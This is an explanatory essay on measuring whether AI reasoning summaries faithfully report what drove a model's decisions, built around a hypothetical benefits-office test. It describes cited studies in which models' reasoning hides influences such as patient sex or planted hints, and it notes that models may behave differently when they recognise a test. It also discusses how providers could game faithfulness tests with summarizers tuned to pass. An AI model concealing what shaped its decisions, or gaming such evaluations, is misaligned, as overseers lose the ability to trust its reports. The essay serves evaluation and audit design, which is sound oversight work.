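The cases also need variety. If everyone judged the same four wrong refusals, the result might depend on some quirk of those four. Yeadon and colleagues faced a similar problem because they had three solutions to each physics question. They calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, since treating the three solutions as independent would have made the results look too certain. The office could draw each person's claims from a pool of forty or more and analyse the results the same way. It should also choose the main comparison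 before collecting data, because four groups allow six comparisons and one may look impressive by chance.

### Planted factors and natural ones

A planted postcode may be easier to notice than the influences that matter in practice. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges for its own evaluations.

Researchers can remove facts from real cases instead of planting anything in them. Bürger and colleagues gave small open-weight models 22 facts from each thyroid patient's record and asked them to choose among ten diagnoses. They deleted one fact at a time and compared 1,000 or more answers with and without it. For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in the cases they analysed, but it almost never appeared as a reason in the reasoning traces.

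In these cases, the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first, so the trace wasn't just a justification for an answer it already had. The researchers also let the model reason without knowing the patient's sex and supplied it only once the model had settled on an answer. This reproduced about 7% of the full effect, so most of the influence must have come through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning never showed it.

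*Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. Researchers took traces where this had happened and copied them, sentence by sentence, after a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual rise. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, so the hint had apparently made the model less inclined to reconsider. A summarizer of such a trace has no sentence about the hint to keep. Stage one would correctly count this as a failure of the trace. Stage two would also detect it, because readers would mispredict what happened when the hint was removed.

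Studying natural factors takes a lot of computing. The experiments by Bürger and colleagues, on models with up to 31 billion parameters, took about 5,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A sensible plan would use planted factors for most of the test and a sample of natural ones to see whether the rates are similar.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that tests which alter the input don't suit explanations a model gives of its own answers, partly because asking for an explanation can itself change how well the model performs. This is less of a problem for reasoning summaries, because the summarizer works on a finished trace and requesting a summary shouldn't affect the decision. Altering the claim can still have side effects. Swapping one postcode for another is safer than deleting it, since the model may treat a missing field as suspicious.

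### Judges that disagree

With thousands of texts, a model will have to judge whether each one gives the postcode as a reason. Young (2026) reports in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that a phrase search backed by a panel of models judged 82.6% of traces to acknowledge the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.7% to do so. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the first method and seventh by Claude's judgments, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

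Most of the disagreement was about what to count. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the panel accepted 883 traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the panel rejected. A test of summaries should fix the question in advance, such as whether the text uses the postcode as a reason, and report results from more than one judge. This need not be expensive, since Claude's verdicts on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99.

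The length of a trace can also bias the comparison. Young's panel read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace. If a judge did that in the benefits office's test, it would miss a postcode that appeared only on the last page, and a summary that included the postcode would seem to have added it.

People should check a sample of the verdicts. Bürger and colleagues labelled 498 themselves and agreed with their judge on 93% to 95%. Even small error rates matter when mentions are rare. Suppose a judge recognizes 95% of real mentions and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other summaries. If 10% of summaries actually name the postcode, the judge will report mentions in 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14%. Researchers who know both rates can correct for this by subtracting the 5% from the reported share and dividing by the difference between 95% and 5%: (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.10.

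### Summarizers built to pass

Once a test becomes standard, providers will have reasons to do well on it. The easiest way to game it would be to have the summarizer list every fact in the prompt as a possible influence. Bürger and colleagues concede that a model that did this would get a perfect score on their measure. In the benefits test, it would name the postcode in all 1,000 summaries, but it would also name the payslips in all 1,000, so the table needs its second column.

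Tuning is harder to catch when it is subtler. For example, a summarizer could learn to report the factors that testers usually plant, such as postcodes and professors' opinions, and still drop everything else. Testers should therefore keep some types of factor secret and replace them regularly. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines whether training a model to improve on one measure of faithfulness also improves it on others. It points out that no measure is a gold standard, so researchers need several. If a new summarizer kept far more planted factors but did not help readers predict the model's decisions any better, the improvement would probably be an artefact of the test.

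Providers should also apply any such training only to the summarizer. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed what can happen when training affects the reasoning trace itself. Training a summarizer to report more is much less risky because it has no decision of its own to conceal.

### What outsiders can test without the traces

Most researchers can't test whether a commercial model's summaries are faithful, because they don't have access to the full reasoning traces. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash because the companies supply only summaries, and comparing those with other models' full traces would have been unfair. Raina and colleagues likewise did not score GPT-5.4's summaries.

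Outsiders can still plant a postcode in a prompt, confirm that it changes a commercial model's decision, and count how often the summary names it. They can also run the prediction test with summaries and post-hoc explanations, and the experiment on people. But they can't find the cause of an omission. In the invented results, they would see that 428 summaries name the postcode and 572 don't, but not that 180 of the omissions came from the summarizer. A customer who complained would not know whether to ask for a better summarizer or a better model.

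A provider could let researchers test its summarizer on traces from open-weight models, without revealing any of its own models' traces. The researchers would have both the full trace and the summary, so they could compare the two. The results would be indirect, because the summarizer might handle the provider's own traces differently, but they would be far better than nothing. People trying to copy the provider's models would gain little, since they would receive only summaries of text they already had.

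For the other half, the provider would have to run stage one on its own models and publish the counts. A table of four numbers for each factor reveals no reasoning that a competitor could train on. For outsiders to trust and use the counts, the provider would also have to disclose

- which model writes the summaries, and the date of every change to it or its prompt
- whether the summarizer sees the prompt and the answer as well as the trace
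- what its instructions tell it to leave out, such as personal details, abandoned attempts or unsafe material
- how often it returns an empty summary, and under what conditions
- how it chose the test cases and what error rates it found for the judge.

Companies may object that publishing the summarizer's full prompt would help people extract hidden reasoning. A list of the categories of information the summarizer omits would be enough for most customers. The benefits office, for example, mainly needs to know whether "personal details" includes postcodes.

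The provider would still be producing these counts itself, so an independent auditor would need to choose a random sample of cases, read the trace and summary for each on the provider's premises, and check the judge's verdicts. If 600 traces name the factor and the summarizer keeps it 70% of the time, the margin of error is about 4 points. An auditor who read 50 of those traces would have a margin of about 13 points, which is still small enough to expose a provider that reported 95%. The auditor would have to repeat the audit whenever the summarizer changed, and the provider would have to keep the traces long enough for the auditor to choose from them.
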